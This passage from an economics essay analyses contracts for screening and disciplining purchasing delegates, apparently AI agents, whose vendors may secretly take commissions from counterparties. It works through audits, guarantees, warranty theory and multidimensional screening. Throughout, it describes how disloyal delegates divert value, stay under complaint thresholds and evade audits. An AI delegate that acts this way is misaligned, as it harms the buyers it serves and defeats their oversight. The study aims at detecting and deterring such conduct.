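The buyer could instead pay vendors a premium to accept less authority. In the example, loyal vendors lose nothing from tighter limits, so even a small premium would persuade them. The skilled-disloyal vendor would lose 15, so it would rather keep the wide authority. This separates loyal from disloyal vendors without an audit, but it doesn't make the buyer any money. Each skilled-disloyal delegate with wide authority diverts another 15 from the buyer, and the buyer can cut its vendor's price by at most 15 before the vendor switches to the narrow contract. Imposing narrow limits on everyone would be at least as good for the buyer.

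Economists have studied contracts that set only an agent's authority, with no payments, such as Bergemann and colleagues' cap on an AI's actions. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) considers a principal who does not know an agent's preferences and can decide only how much discretion to grant. It finds that the best policy is to set one cap for all agents (pooling) if the principal's utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors are disproportionately bad. If utility is less concave, offering different terms of discretion is better. A buyer whose delegate could make one ruinous purchase is closer to the pooling case than a buyer of many small items.

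*Delegation without Priors* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which the principal knows only that the agent's upward bias lies between zero and *b* and wants the best protection against the worst case. The solution is the partly random delegation rule that would be best if the bias were known to be *b*. A buyer following this logic would set limits as if every agent were the most biased one on offer, and would not try to screen.

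### Limits on what a vendor can pay

A guarantee deters a vendor only up to the amount the vendor can lose. In *Warranties*, a survey of the economic literature, Wehrt (1998) notes that warranties are credible because courts enforce them, except when a firm dissolves before its products' defects appear. A vendor that expects to dissolve that soon can sign any guarantee without expecting to pay for a breach.

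How much liability the buyer needs depends on what the contract is meant to do. The table covers only the two skilled vendors, with an assumed outcome guarantee of 100 and an assumed false-report rate of 2%.

| Purpose | Conduct guarantee needed if audits catch 10% | Conduct guarantee needed if audits catch 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the disloyal vendor, with no extra authority | None, but the window is narrow | None, but the window is narrow |
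| Reveal it when extra authority is worth 15 to it | Over 162.5 | Over 1,300 |
| Keep it out altogether | Over 475 | Over 3,800 |

Each figure is the side income at stake minus the outcome guarantee's contribution of 2, all divided by the difference between the audit's probability of reporting a disloyal delegate and its probability of reporting a loyal one. A weaker audit makes this difference smaller and the required penalty larger, so a delegate with limited liability is less likely to be able to pay it.

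If a vendor can lose no more than its fee, the guaranteed contract offers a full refund when the job fails or an audit reports a breach. Assuming failures and breach reports are independent for each type, the chance of a refund is 6.9% for the skilled-loyal vendor, 16.3% for the skilled-disloyal one and 21.6% for the unskilled-loyal one. A premium between about 1.5 and 3.9 still attracts only the skilled-loyal vendor. But if the contract also gives the skilled-disloyal vendor just over 2 in extra side income, no premium can separate the two. Refunds can never stop the skilled-disloyal vendor from taking the job, since it makes 20 even when it receives no fee.

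In theory, the answer is different when liability has no limit. In *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (1988), Riordan and Sappington study a buyer who does not know a seller's costs but later sees a public signal correlated with them. They give conditions under which the buyer does as well as one who knows the costs from the start. Danau and Vinella (2016) explain how such contracts work in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*. Each type's contract includes a bet on the signal that breaks even for that type and loses money for any type that imitates it. Here, the audit could be the signal, and the seller's net cost would be its running cost minus its side income.

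In the example, this would leave every vendor with zero profit. The skilled-disloyal vendor would have to pay the buyer 20 for the job, so the buyer would end up with 60 + 20 = 80, the same as from the skilled-loyal vendor, and disloyalty would cost the buyer nothing. However, to stop the skilled-disloyal vendor from posing as the unskilled-disloyal one, the contract for the unskilled-disloyal vendor would have to pay more after a failure or a reported breach than after a clean job. That would be absurd, because the vendor could then earn more by failing on purpose.

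Danau and Vinella focus on the other difficulty, that an agent that loses the bet may be unable to pay. In their model, if the agent's liability is below a cut-off, the buyer has to order quantities that would be inefficient under full information. The cut-off depends on how costs and the signal's probabilities vary across types. For a buyer of delegates, the nearest equivalent would be to entrust a vendor with a smaller purchase than its skill justifies.

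### A disloyal vendor that behaves

So far, each delegate's loyalty has been fixed, but a vendor that takes commissions may be able to stop taking them for one contract. If the skilled-disloyal vendor does this, its delegate performs exactly like a skilled-loyal one.

Under guarantees of 100 and 200, diverting value brings the vendor 40 and raises its expected payments by 18, so the vendor keeps diverting. Once the conduct guarantee exceeds 475, diverting is no longer profitable. Above this threshold, which is also the threshold for exclusion, a vendor that can't change its delegate's behaviour refuses the contract, while one that can change it signs and stops diverting. At a price of 35 and a conduct guarantee of 500, the second vendor breaks even by serving the buyer and loses 2 by diverting. The buyer gets the full 100 from the delegate either way.

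The guarantee here deters diversion but doesn't show whether the vendor is loyal. A buyer who takes a signed guarantee as proof of loyalty may give the same vendor its next job without one, and the diversion will start again. The guarantee also fails to deter diversion if the buyer still offers the plain contract, because a disloyal vendor can choose that contract and make 40.

Wehrt attributes a similar view of warranties to Priest, whose "investment theory" treats a warranty as a way to control how much effort manufacturers and customers put into keeping a product working. A manufacturer that must cover the customer's loss will invest in quality until the next improvement costs more than the loss it prevents. But a customer with a generous warranty may take less care of the product, just as a buyer with a generous outcome guarantee may take less care in instructing the delegate. Wehrt reports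 that partial warranties can be better when the customer also influences the failure rate.

Competition may not produce the guarantees needed for discipline. Choi and Spier (2010), in *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?*, model a competitive market in which accident risk depends on the manufacturer's hidden precautions and the customer's type. Agreed damages could give manufacturers a reason to take care, but each firm has an incentive to lower the damages along with its price.

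The example also ignores the cost of audits. Under the menu with guarantees of 100 and 200, the buyer expects to collect 4 from auditing a loyal vendor. If an audit costs more than that, the buyer has no reason to carry it out after signing the contract, and vendors can work this out in advance.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI providers that may secretly use a cheaper model. The user first sees a cheap, noisy signal of quality and then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection. An earlier version, *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues), gives the example of compiling AI-written code, which costs almost nothing, and then hiring an expert to read it. Both versions deal with a provider's hidden choice after signing the contract, so they are more relevant to disciplining agents than to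 screening them.

Inspection can cost so much that the contract becomes worthless. In one example, the better model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the user, leaving a gain of 1 to share. But the user can verify which model the provider chose only by paying 1 for an inspection, which uses up the whole gain.

In the running example, auditing a random one in ten jobs with a conduct guarantee of 2,000 creates the same expected payments as auditing every job with a guarantee of 200. Saig and colleagues show that a user who can commit to random inspections, and whose best contract needs costly ones, can always save by inspecting less often and promising larger payments for a good result, so no contract is optimal. They call contracts with very rare inspections impractical because the payments become astronomical. An optimal contract does exist if the user cannot commit to a rate of inspection,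 or if an inspection can only reduce the provider's pay.

Another test of contracts used question-answering data from three older OpenAI models and assumed that an answer better than a reference answer was worth $2 to the user. The best contract called for inspecting only short answers. It paid $0.47 for a short answer that passed inspection and $0.03 for a long answer, and it left the user 14% better off than the closest contract without optional inspection.

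### What warranty theory assumes

The two guarantees in the example match two cases in the classic theory of warranties. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asks whether a single seller can mislead buyers who have no experience of its product. In the first case, the seller can make claims that an outsider can later verify at no cost, such as how much a diamond weighs. In the second, quality is too costly to describe or verify, but everyone can see whether the product breaks down.

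In Grossman's first case, sellers cannot lie, and buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what a seller says. Suppose a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says "at least six", buyers infer that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they infer that the box is empty. Every seller therefore does best to tell the whole truth. A conduct guarantee is close to this kind of statement, because a disloyal vendor would find it expensive to promise to take no money from lessors and to pay if an audit finds otherwise. On Grossman's logic, buyers should assume that a vendor that could cheaply make this promise and doesn't is taking commissions.

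For the second case, Grossman assumes that buyers dislike risk and that only the seller's quality affects the chance of a breakdown. A *full warranty* pays the buyer the entire difference in value between a working product and a broken one, so the buyer will pay the same price whatever the quality. It also creates the largest total gain for buyer and seller together. A seller would therefore offer a smaller warranty only if it expected to earn more at the buyer's expense, and the buyer, realizing this, would refuse. As a result, all sellers offer the same full warranty, and the buyer learns nothing about quality but doesn't need to, because the warranty covers any loss from a breakdown.

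Sellers pool in Grossman's model but separate in Spence's 1977 model of product failure. As Grossman describes Spence's model, many sellers compete, their production costs depend on quality, and their customers differ in how much they dislike risk. High-quality firms offer larger warranties than low-quality ones, so buyers can infer quality from the warranty. To do so, buyers must know how warranties and quality are related in the market, which Grossman's buyers don't need to know.

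Both models need an event that buyer and seller can verify, and disloyalty is hard to verify. A full warranty on the dental practice's scanner lease would pay 40 whenever the practice ended up with 60 instead of 100. The skilled-disloyal vendor would then have to give up everything it had diverted, and the buyer would need no audit. But a claim would require proof that a better lease had been available. In the example, an outsider can verify only much cruder failures, which occur in just 7% of a skilled-disloyal delegate's jobs even though the delegate costs the buyer 40 on average.

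Wehrt's survey distinguishes what economists call *experience* properties, which customers discover after buying, such as how long a product lasts, from *credence* properties, which they may never be able to judge, such as whether a medical treatment helped. Wehrt notes that warranties deal with experience properties. Competence is partly an experience property, while loyalty is often a credence property. Audits are meant to make loyalty verifiable, so a conduct guarantee can be no better than the audit behind it. The guarantee must also last long enough, because many warranties expire after a year, and a clause that favours the lessor may not cost the practice anything until the third year of the lease.

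Buyers must also estimate the risk realistically. According to Wehrt, Spence showed that a competitive market offers no warranties if risk-neutral customers systematically underestimate how often products fail. Suppose a buyer of delegates thinks that payouts happen a third as often as they do. The buyer would value a skilled-loyal vendor's guarantees at 3 and refuse to pay the premium of 9 the vendor needs, even though the guarantees would return 9 on average.

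## How does correlation between the traits change the best menu?

With guarantees of 100 and 200, any premium from 9 to just under 24 attracts only the skilled-loyal vendor. That range depends on the four types' expected payments and not on how common each type is, because each vendor compares only its own profit under each contract. Correlation between competence and loyalty therefore cannot change whether a separating menu works. Rochet and Stole show that, for a given set of allocations, the smallest rent each type can receive also depends on which types exist and not on how common they are.

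Perfect correlation is an exception because it removes two of the types. At *r* = +1, every delegate is either skilled and loyal or unskilled and disloyal. An outcome guarantee of 100 then separates them without an audit, since one type expects to pay 5 and the other 35. At *r* = −1, no delegate is both skilled and loyal, so no menu can select one. At any correlation in between, all four types exist and all the constraints apply. But at *r* = 0.98, only 0.5% of delegates are skilled and disloyal, and a buyer may accept them rather than pay to keep them out.

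### When screening is worth its cost

Suppose the buyer can see skill and considers only skilled delegates. The chance that one of them is loyal is *q* = (1 + *r*)/2. The buyer has three options:

- hire without screening, at a price of 20;
- offer only the strict contract described earlier, with a price of 35, an outcome guarantee of 100 and a conduct guarantee of 500;
- do the deal without a delegate.

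Only the loyal vendor signs the strict contract. It returns 15 to the buyer on average, so the net price is again 20. Assume drafting the contract and retaining an auditor costs the buyer 3, whether or not the vendor signs. If the vendor refuses, the buyer acts alone, which leaves the buyer 50 better off and saves the price of 20. This is as good as hiring a delegate worth 70.

Before subtracting the price of 20, the three options are worth:

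- hiring blind: 100*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 + 40*q*;
- screening: 100*q* + 70(1 − *q*) − 3 = 67 + 30*q*;
- acting alone: 70.

| *r* | Chance of loyalty, *q* | Hiring blind | Screening | Acting alone | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 62 | 68.5 | 70 | Act alone |
| −0.6 | 0.20 | 68 | 73 | 70 | Screen |
| 0 | 0.50 | 80 | 82 | 70 | Screen |
| +0.6 | 0.80 | 92 | 91 | 70 | Hire blind (pool) |

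Screening is better than hiring blind when *q* is below 0.7 and better than acting alone when *q* is above 0.1, so the buyer should screen when the correlation *r* is between −0.8 and +0.4. Above that range, so few skilled delegates are disloyal that the buyer does better to hire blind. Below it, so few skilled delegates are loyal that the contract isn't worth preparing. Screening adds most at *r* = −0.5, where it is worth 74.5 and each of the other options is worth 70.

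The thresholds depend on the cost of screening, *c*, and on the value of the buyer's fallback, *b*, which is 70 here. Screening is the best option if

*c* < (1 − *q*)(*b* − 60) and *c* < *q*(100 − *b*).

The first condition compares the cost of screening with what the buyer saves by avoiding disloyal delegates, and the second compares it with what the buyer gains by finding loyal ones. If screening costs 6 instead of 3, the range shrinks to *r* between −0.6 and −0.2, and it disappears when the cost exceeds 7.5. A better fallback moves the range upwards. A buyer who can easily find another vendor might have a fallback worth 90, and should then screen when *r* is between −0.4 and +0.8. If the fallback is worth 60 or less, screening is never the best option, because even a disloyal delegate is at least as good as none.

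### How correlation changes which constraints bind

A buyer who sees neither trait has to consider all four types at once. In *Multi-dimensional screening* (1999), Armstrong and Rochet fully solve the simplest model of this kind, in which each of two hidden traits takes two values. The following example has the same structure, with illustrative numbers.

A firm sells two goods. Each customer's taste for each good is either 2 or 3, and half of the customers have the higher taste for any given good. A customer with tastes *a* and *b* values amounts *x* and *y* of the goods at *ax* + *by*, and these amounts cost the firm (*x*² + *y*²)/2 to produce. If the firm could see tastes, it would supply each customer with an amount of each good equal to their taste for it. When it cannot see them, it still supplies 3 of a good to customers whose taste for it is 3, but the amounts it supplies when the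 taste is 2 depend on the correlation between the two tastes.

| *r* | Amount of each good for customers keen on neither | Amount of the less-liked good for customers keen on one |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | 1.875 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| +0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The firm holds these amounts below 2 to make the bundles less tempting to keener customers. At *r* = −0.6, 80% of customers are keen on exactly one good and only 10% are keen on both. The firm gives customers who are keen on one good almost the ideal amount of the other, since few customers are keen on both and might switch to that bundle. It sells nothing to the 10% who are keen on neither good, because any bundle for them would force it to leave a surplus to everyone else. At *r* = +0.6, customers keen on neither good make up 40% of the market, so selling to them is worth leaving that surplus.

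The correlation also changes which incentive constraints bind. At *r* = 0, customers keen on both goods get a surplus of 2 from their own bundle. They would also get 2 from a bundle meant for customers keen on one good, but only 1 from the bundle meant for customers keen on neither, so only the first alternative constrains the firm. At *r* = +0.6, all of these bundles would give them 2, so both constraints bind. The change happens at *r* = 1/3. Above that point, the amount of each good depends only on the customer's taste for that good, so the firm could sell the two goods separately.

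Yang (2025), in *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, makes the general point that correlation affects the payoff of whoever writes the menu, and that payoff determines which incentive constraints bind at the best menu. Correlation does not change the set of constraints, as long as every combination of traits is possible.

In this example, the keenest customers get the amounts they would get under full information. Economists call this "no distortion at the top", and it is a standard result with one hidden trait but less reliable with two. *Three-types models of multidimensional screening* finds that it fails in a framework like Armstrong and Rochet's but with only three types. A buyer of delegates therefore can't assume they should offer the skilled-loyal vendor the same contract they would offer if they knew its type.

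### When a wasteful term helps

Some contract terms are useful only for screening. An insurer might require applicants to climb stairs or wait in line, though neither improves the insurance. Yang asks when the party writing the menu should use such terms. In the model, a contract has a price, one *productive* term, such as the amount of insurance cover, and any number of *costly* terms, which create no joint gain.

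Under the main theorem, costly terms are unnecessary if two conditions hold. First, types who want the productive term more must tend to find the costly terms easier, meaning that their whole distribution of ease with those terms is at least as high as that of types who want the productive term less. Second, if more of the productive term raises the joint gain from one type, it must also raise the joint gain from every type that wants the term more.

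Yang illustrates the theorem with an insurer that faces equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk customers. Low-risk customers value full cover at 2 and cost the insurer nothing. High-risk customers value it at 3 and cost 2.5. Without a costly term, the insurer earns the most by charging everyone 2, for an average profit of 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 per customer.

Now suppose the insurer's office is at the top of a staircase. Low-risk customers climb it without effort, but high-risk customers would pay 1 to avoid the climb. At a price of 2, high-risk customers would gain nothing from buying, so they stay away. The insurer earns 2 from half of the customers, an average of 1 across all customers. Requiring the climb helps the insurer because the customers who most want insurance find the stairs hardest.

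If the costly term is a queue, and high-risk customers don't mind waiting, the theorem's condition holds. The insurer could still use the queue by selling full cover for 2, and half cover for 0.5 to anyone who waits for half the maximum time. Low-risk customers, who would pay 0.5 to avoid that wait, would take full cover, and high-risk customers would take half cover. But the insurer would earn only 0.625 on average, less than it earns by charging everyone 2.

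The proof depends on which types want to imitate which others. In a *downward* deviation, a type with a strong taste for the productive term takes the contract meant for a type with a weaker taste for it. An *upward* deviation is the reverse. Suppose a contract requires an action that its intended type would pay 4 to avoid. The firm could drop the action and raise the price by 4. The intended type would be equally well off, and the firm would gain the 4 that was previously wasted.

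If types with stronger tastes find the action easier, replacing it with a payment of 4 doesn't make them more tempted to take a contract meant for types with weaker tastes. The action would have cost them at most 4, and they would now pay the full 4. If the action would have cost them 10, the replacement would make that contract 6 cheaper for them, so the firm would have a reason to keep the action.

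Upward deviations may become more tempting, but Yang proves that the best menu that prevents all downward deviations also prevents all upward ones. The proof assumes that the productive term is the only one to screen on and that the condition on the joint gain holds.

Yang's converse is only partial. If ease with some costly term tends to fall as the taste for the productive term rises, the best menu must use a costly term for some preferences, but not necessarily for all. Yang (2022), an earlier version of *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, applies the same reasoning to delay. A seller can profit from offering a discount for waiting if the customers who value the product most are the least patient, but never if they are the most patient.

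The theorem can fail when buyers compete. Yang considers a single employer that can ask applicants for a credential. Able applicants find both the work and the credential easier, so the employer can screen with wages alone. When firms compete, able workers have better outside offers, and the constraint that matters is the upward one, which stops less able workers from imitating them. Credentials can then be useful, as in Spence's model of job-market signalling. Similarly, buyers competing for the same few skilled-loyal delegates could require certificates that a single large buyer wouldn't need.

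### Eagerness is different from competence

The correlation in Yang's theorem is between how valuable the productive term is to a type and how easy the costly term is for it, not the correlation *r* between competence and loyalty. For a delegate's vendor, the productive term is being hired, which is worth the vendor's side income minus its running cost, before any price is counted.

| Type | Value of being hired, before the price | Finds audits easy | Finds a skill test easy |
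|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled-disloyal | +20 | No | Yes |
| Unskilled-disloyal | +5 | No | No |
| Unskilled-loyal | −10 | Yes | No |
| Skilled-loyal | −20 | Yes | Yes |

A conduct guarantee fits Yang's definition of a costly term because its audit uses up money, while its payments only move money between the parties. The two most eager types are the ones that find the guarantee hard to satisfy, so Yang's correlation is negative for audits at every value of *r*. As with the staircase, the theorem therefore gives the buyer no reason to drop the audit, even if the market is full of skilled and loyal delegates. The buyer might still drop it above *r* = +0.4 because of its cost.

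With a skill test, the most eager and least eager types both find the test easy, so the theorem's condition fails whenever all four types exist. At *r* = +1, only the unskilled-disloyal and skilled-loyal types remain, and the more eager of the two finds the test hard. At *r* = −1, only the skilled-disloyal and unskilled-loyal types remain, and the more eager of the two finds it easy. In these two cases, Yang's correlation has the opposite sign to *r*.

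The two correlations would have the same sign in a market where vendors had no side income and skilled delegates were cheaper to run, so that eagerness depended only on skill. The costly term would also have to be something that loyal vendors find easier at any level of skill, such as a long disclosure form. The share of vendors that find the form easy would then be (1 + *r*)/2 among skilled vendors and (1 − *r*)/2 among unskilled ones, and Yang's positive correlation would hold exactly when *r* is zero or more. Even a small side income would break this match, because a disloyal vendor would want the job more than an equally skilled loyal one and would find the form harder.

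### When one contract for everyone is best

Yang's theorem also covers products sold in bundles, because a firm can treat a smaller bundle as the full one with something useful taken away. Yang uses this to recover Haghpanah and Hartline's (2021) result that selling only the full bundle is best if customers who value it more also tend to get a larger share of that value from each smaller bundle.

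Suppose half of a software firm's customers value the full package at 100 and half value it at 50, and copies cost nothing to make. A basic version is worth 80 to the first group and 30 to the second, or 80% and 60% of what the full package is worth to them. Selling only the full package at 50 brings in 50 per customer. If the firm also sold the basic version at 30, it could charge no more than 50 for the full package, because the first group would otherwise switch to the basic version. The second group would buy the basic version, and average revenue would fall to 40 per customer.

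Now suppose the basic version is worth 50 to the first customer and 45 to the second. The firm can sell it for 45 and the full package for 95, which brings in 70 on average. Separation works because the customer with the higher value loses much more than the other by taking the basic version instead of the full package.

Yang (2026), in *Screening Frontiers*, goes further and identifies menus that stay optimal however many customers there are of each type, so only the prices have to change when those numbers do. Yang assumes that customers can be ranked so that higher types value every product more. The firm should then judge a product by how much customers value it and by how much those values differ proportionally. Large proportional differences hurt the firm because they let customers keep more rent per unit of value created.

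In one of Yang's examples, a product has functionality α and design β, both between 0 and 1. A customer of type *t*, between 1 and 2, values it at (α + *t*)^β. With β = 1, raising functionality from 0 to 1 moves customers' values from the range 1–2 to the range 2–3. The values are higher and proportionally closer together, so every product should have full functionality. With α = 1, raising design from 0.5 to 1 moves values from about 1.41–1.73 to 2–3. The values are higher but more spread out, so the firm should offer several levels of design. Both conclusions hold for any distribution of *t*.

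Delegates do not meet this condition, under which *r* would affect only the prices in the buyer's menu. They fail it because which vendor values a contract more depends on the contract's terms. Before any price is included, the plain contract is worth −10 to the unskilled-loyal vendor and −20 to the skilled-loyal one. With guarantees of 100 and 200, the order reverses, and the contract is worth −34 to the unskilled-loyal vendor and −29 to the skilled-loyal one.

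*Screening Frontiers* also identifies limits on when burdensome terms help, using the example of governments that combine taxes with ordeals such as complicated claim forms. An ordeal cannot help if people with higher ability find it easier. Even if they find it harder, it does not help when it makes take-up less responsive to a small tax cut. Similarly, an audit might not be worth using even if disloyal vendors dislike it.

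### When revealing a trait would lower the vendor's pay

Correlation gives a buyer another way to use a menu, because learning one trait provides evidence about the other. But a vendor may hide the first trait if it expects the buyer to use this evidence against it.

*Regulating a multiproduct and multitype monopolist* (Szalay, 2010, preliminary draft) studies a regulator that sets the output of a firm making two goods. The firm privately knows its cost of making each. Suppose the second good's cost matters for the first good only as evidence about the first good's cost. Szalay finds that the regulator should ignore this evidence when using it would give the firm a reason to misreport, and should set the same output schedule for the first good whatever the second good costs. The regulator could still induce the firm to reveal the second good's cost and vary the schedule with it, but the rents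 this requires would exceed the benefit.

Huang (2026), in *Screening Workers with Affirmative Action*, shows that the direction of the correlation can determine whether the groups separate. An employer doesn't know a worker's cost of production or whether the worker belongs to a protected group. Members can prove or hide their membership, and non-members can't fake it. Membership doesn't directly affect a worker's payoff, but it changes the worker's likely cost and may bring the employer a tax credit.

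Under some regularity conditions, Huang's result has two parts:

- If members of the group tend to have higher costs, the best menu separates hired workers by both cost and group.
- If they tend to have lower costs, the best menu without a tax credit separates workers by cost but pools the two groups. With a tax credit, the employer separates the groups among lower-cost workers and may still pool them among higher-cost ones.

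The employer pays low-cost workers rents so that they don't claim high costs, and it limits those rents by asking high-cost workers to produce less than would be efficient. It reduces output less in a group with few low-cost workers, because it has fewer rents to save there. In Huang's numerical example, the cost parameter runs from 0 to 1. Without a tax credit, a worker with a cost of 0.1 would produce about 0.51 under the protected group's contract and 0.32 under the other group's. More output means more rent, so protected workers are willing to prove their membership. If the two groups' cost distributions were swapped, proving membership would get protected workers the worse contract, so they would hide their status and the employer would do best to offer both groups the same terms.

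Suppose a loyal vendor could prove its loyalty by opening its accounts, and a disloyal one could not fake the proof. Skilled delegates cost 20 to run and unskilled ones cost 10, so the average running cost is 15 + 5*r* among loyal delegates and 15 − 5*r* among disloyal ones. When *r* is positive, proof of loyalty suggests high running costs, which supports a case for higher pay. When *r* is negative, it suggests low costs, and a loyal vendor may prefer to withhold the proof if the buyer would respond by offering less.

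Two differences weaken the comparison. The buyer values loyalty for its own sake, which works like a tax credit and favours separation. Loyalty also affects the vendor's payoff through side income, which Huang's model doesn't allow for.

### When two hidden traits cancel out

In insurance, adverse selection normally means that higher-risk people buy more cover, so the insured make more claims than the uninsured would have. A second hidden trait, such as caution, can cancel or reverse this pattern. Economists call the reversed pattern *advantageous selection*.

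Suppose half of a population expects losses of 30 and the other half expects losses of 10. Half are cautious and would pay 30 more than their expected loss for full cover, while the rest would pay only 2 more. At a price of 36, all the cautious people buy insurance and nobody else does. The result then depends on the correlation between risk and caution:

| Correlation between risk and caution | Average loss of the insured | Average loss of the uninsured |
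|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 14 | 26 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| +0.6 | 26 | 14 |

The result also depends on the price. At a price of 31, high-risk people who aren't cautious would also buy insurance, leaving only low-risk people uninsured, and the usual pattern would return.

In 2006, Finkelstein and McGarry reported this kind of cancellation in American long-term care insurance. Some people bought cover because they privately expected to need care, and others because they strongly preferred to be insured. The second group needed less care than insurers expected. Overall, people with more insurance were not at higher risk, even though both groups had private information.

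A second trait alone is not enough to cause a full reversal. In theory, a reversal occurs under perfect competition only if insurers charge a large enough margin above expected claims. If insurers have market power, it can occur when high-risk people are sufficiently less cautious than others.

The type of selection can also affect how elaborate the rules should be. In one application in *Screening Frontiers*, a regulator oversees a monopolist that has detailed data on its customers. Yang finds that the regulator should require one price for everyone when selection is advantageous or only mildly adverse. When adverse selection is severe, the regulator should allow personalised prices and use taxes to pass the gains to customers.

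Competence and loyalty can offset each other in a similar way. Suppose the buyer can see neither trait and offers both the plain contract and the outcome guarantee of 100 at a premium of 10. Only the two skilled types take the guarantee.

| *r* | Average value of delegates with the guarantee | Average value of delegates without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 68 | 57 | 11 |
| 0 | 80 | 52.5 | 27.5 |
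| +0.6 | 92 | 48 | 44 |

The difference equals 27.5 × (1 + *r*), so it shrinks toward zero as *r* approaches −1. When *r* is close to −1, the guarantee still sorts vendors perfectly by skill, but nearly all of the skilled delegates are disloyal and nearly all of the unskilled ones are loyal. A buyer who judged the guarantee by the average value of the deals would wrongly conclude that they had learned nothing from it.

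## When does visible skill hide disloyalty?

Buyers can often see a delegate's skill, for example from its past deals or its vendor's willingness to sign an outcome guarantee. Visible skill can make disloyalty harder to notice in three ways. Buyers may treat skill as evidence of loyalty, a skilled delegate can divert value and still deliver a respectable deal, and skill may help a delegate avoid detection. Only the inference from skill to loyalty depends on the correlation *r*.

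### Skill as evidence of loyalty

At *r* = +0.6, a visibly skilled delegate is loyal with probability 0.8. A buyer who knows this has good reason to relax, but one skilled delegate in five still diverts 40, so the buyer loses an average of 8 per job.

This trust also affects how the buyer should read an audit. Suppose an audit reports a breach by a skilled delegate. At *r* = +0.6, the probability that the delegate is disloyal is

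0.2 × 0.10 / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.56,

so a buyer who dismisses the report as a false alarm will be right 44% of the time. At *r* = −0.6, the same report makes disloyalty 95% likely. A clean audit says little in a trusted market, since it lowers the probability of disloyalty only from 20% to 19%.

A buyer can be right to relax screening and still lose more to diversion. In the earlier example where the buyer sees skill, diversion costs nothing up to *r* = +0.4, because the buyer either screens or acts alone. Just above +0.4, the buyer hires without screening, and 30% of skilled delegates divert 40, an average loss of 12 per job. The loss falls to 8 at *r* = +0.6 and to zero at *r* = +1, so it is largest where skill is already a fairly good sign of loyalty. The buyer accepts the loss because preventing it would cost more.

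A buyer can also misjudge the correlation. A buyer who believes that *r* is +0.6 when it is really −0.6 hires without screening, which is worth 5 less per job than screening.

### Deals that still look acceptable

A dental practice whose last delegate was honest but unskilled would see nothing wrong with a scanner lease worth 60. The skilled but disloyal delegate that signed it would even look more reliable than its predecessor, because it fails in 7% of jobs rather than 20%.

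A more skilled delegate can divert more without the buyer noticing, because it can divert the difference between the best deal it could get and the worst deal the buyer accepts without complaint. If the buyer complains about any deal worth less than 60, a delegate capable of getting 100 can divert 40, and one capable of getting 140 can divert 80. An unskilled delegate capable of getting only 60 can't divert anything unnoticed.

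A buyer who knows that a delegate is skilled should expect 100 and complain about 60. Skill hides disloyalty only when the buyer doesn't know what a skilled delegate could have achieved, which is likely for a purchase as rare as a scanner lease. A record of verifiable failures doesn't help much, because a buyer would need the results of roughly 800 jobs to tell a 7% failure rate from a 5% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection.

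### Diversion that audits miss

In the example, audits catch skilled-disloyal delegates a third as often as unskilled-disloyal ones. With a conduct guarantee of 200, the unskilled vendor expects to pay 60 in penalties for diverting 15, or 4 per unit diverted. The skilled vendor expects to pay 20 for diverting 40, or 0.5 per unit. These figures don't depend on *r*.

The difference matters most when vendors can choose to stop diverting. Under an outcome guarantee of 100, diversion raises the unskilled vendor's failure rate from 20% to 35%, which raises its expected payments by 15. This equals its side income, so any conduct guarantee makes diversion unprofitable. The skilled vendor stops only when the conduct guarantee exceeds 475.

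Moderate guarantees can therefore change the correlation that buyers observe. Suppose every buyer requires guarantees of 100 and 200, at a price that all vendors accept. The unskilled-disloyal vendors start serving their buyers, but the skilled-disloyal ones keep diverting. If the underlying correlation between skill and loyalty was +0.6, the correlation between skill and loyal behaviour becomes −0.33, because only skilled delegates still behave disloyally.

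### When a buyer should prefer visible mediocrity

Suppose the buyer can see skill, offers no guarantees and pays everyone 20. If *r* is the correlation between skill and loyalty, a skilled delegate is worth 60 + 20(1 + *r*) on average, and an unskilled one is worth 45 + 7.5(1 − *r*). The first value is above 60 and the second is below 60 whenever *r* is above −1. Even a disloyal skilled delegate is worth as much as the best unskilled one, so the buyer should never choose a visibly unskilled delegate.

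The answer changes if a skilled-disloyal delegate diverts 80 and leaves the buyer only 20. A skilled delegate is then worth 20 + 40(1 + *r*) on average. Setting this equal to the value of an unskilled delegate gives

60 + 40*r* = 52.5 − 7.5*r*, so *r* = −7.5/47.5 ≈ −0.16.

Below this correlation, the buyer does better with a visibly unskilled delegate. In general, if a skilled but disloyal delegate leaves the buyer with *D*, the threshold is (5 − *D*)/(115 − *D*). The last column of the table shows how the threshold changes if the buyer can hire unskilled vendors for 10, their running cost, while still paying skilled ones 20.

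| What a skilled-disloyal delegate leaves the buyer | Prefer unskilled if *r* is below (same price) | Prefer unskilled if *r* is below (unskilled cost 10 less) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Never | −0.64 |
| 40 | −0.47 | −0.20 |
| 20 | −0.16 | +0.05 |
| 0 | +0.04 | +0.22 |

The bottom row shows that a buyer may prefer unskilled delegates even when skilled ones are just as likely to be loyal. Disloyal unskilled delegates do less harm because they have less value to divert. If vendors can afford large penalties, the buyer can instead use guarantees to screen them. With an outcome guarantee of 100, a conduct guarantee above 975 would keep out even a skilled but disloyal vendor that diverts 80.

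### Why weak rulers hire mediocre viziers

Rulers face a harsher version of this choice when they appoint their closest subordinates. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin model a ruler who picks a vizier knowing that the vizier may later side with an enemy. Competence and loyalty are linked because a competent vizier is better at judging which enemies can win. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times column by one of the two researchers, explains that able subordinates tend to recognise a leader's weaknesses and switch sides.

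The following numbers are invented to show the mechanism. A challenger approaches the vizier and is strong with probability *p*. If the vizier joins a strong challenger, the ruler falls and the vizier gains 50. If the vizier joins a weak challenger, the plot fails and the ruler punishes the vizier, who loses 100. A vizier who stays loyal gains and loses nothing.

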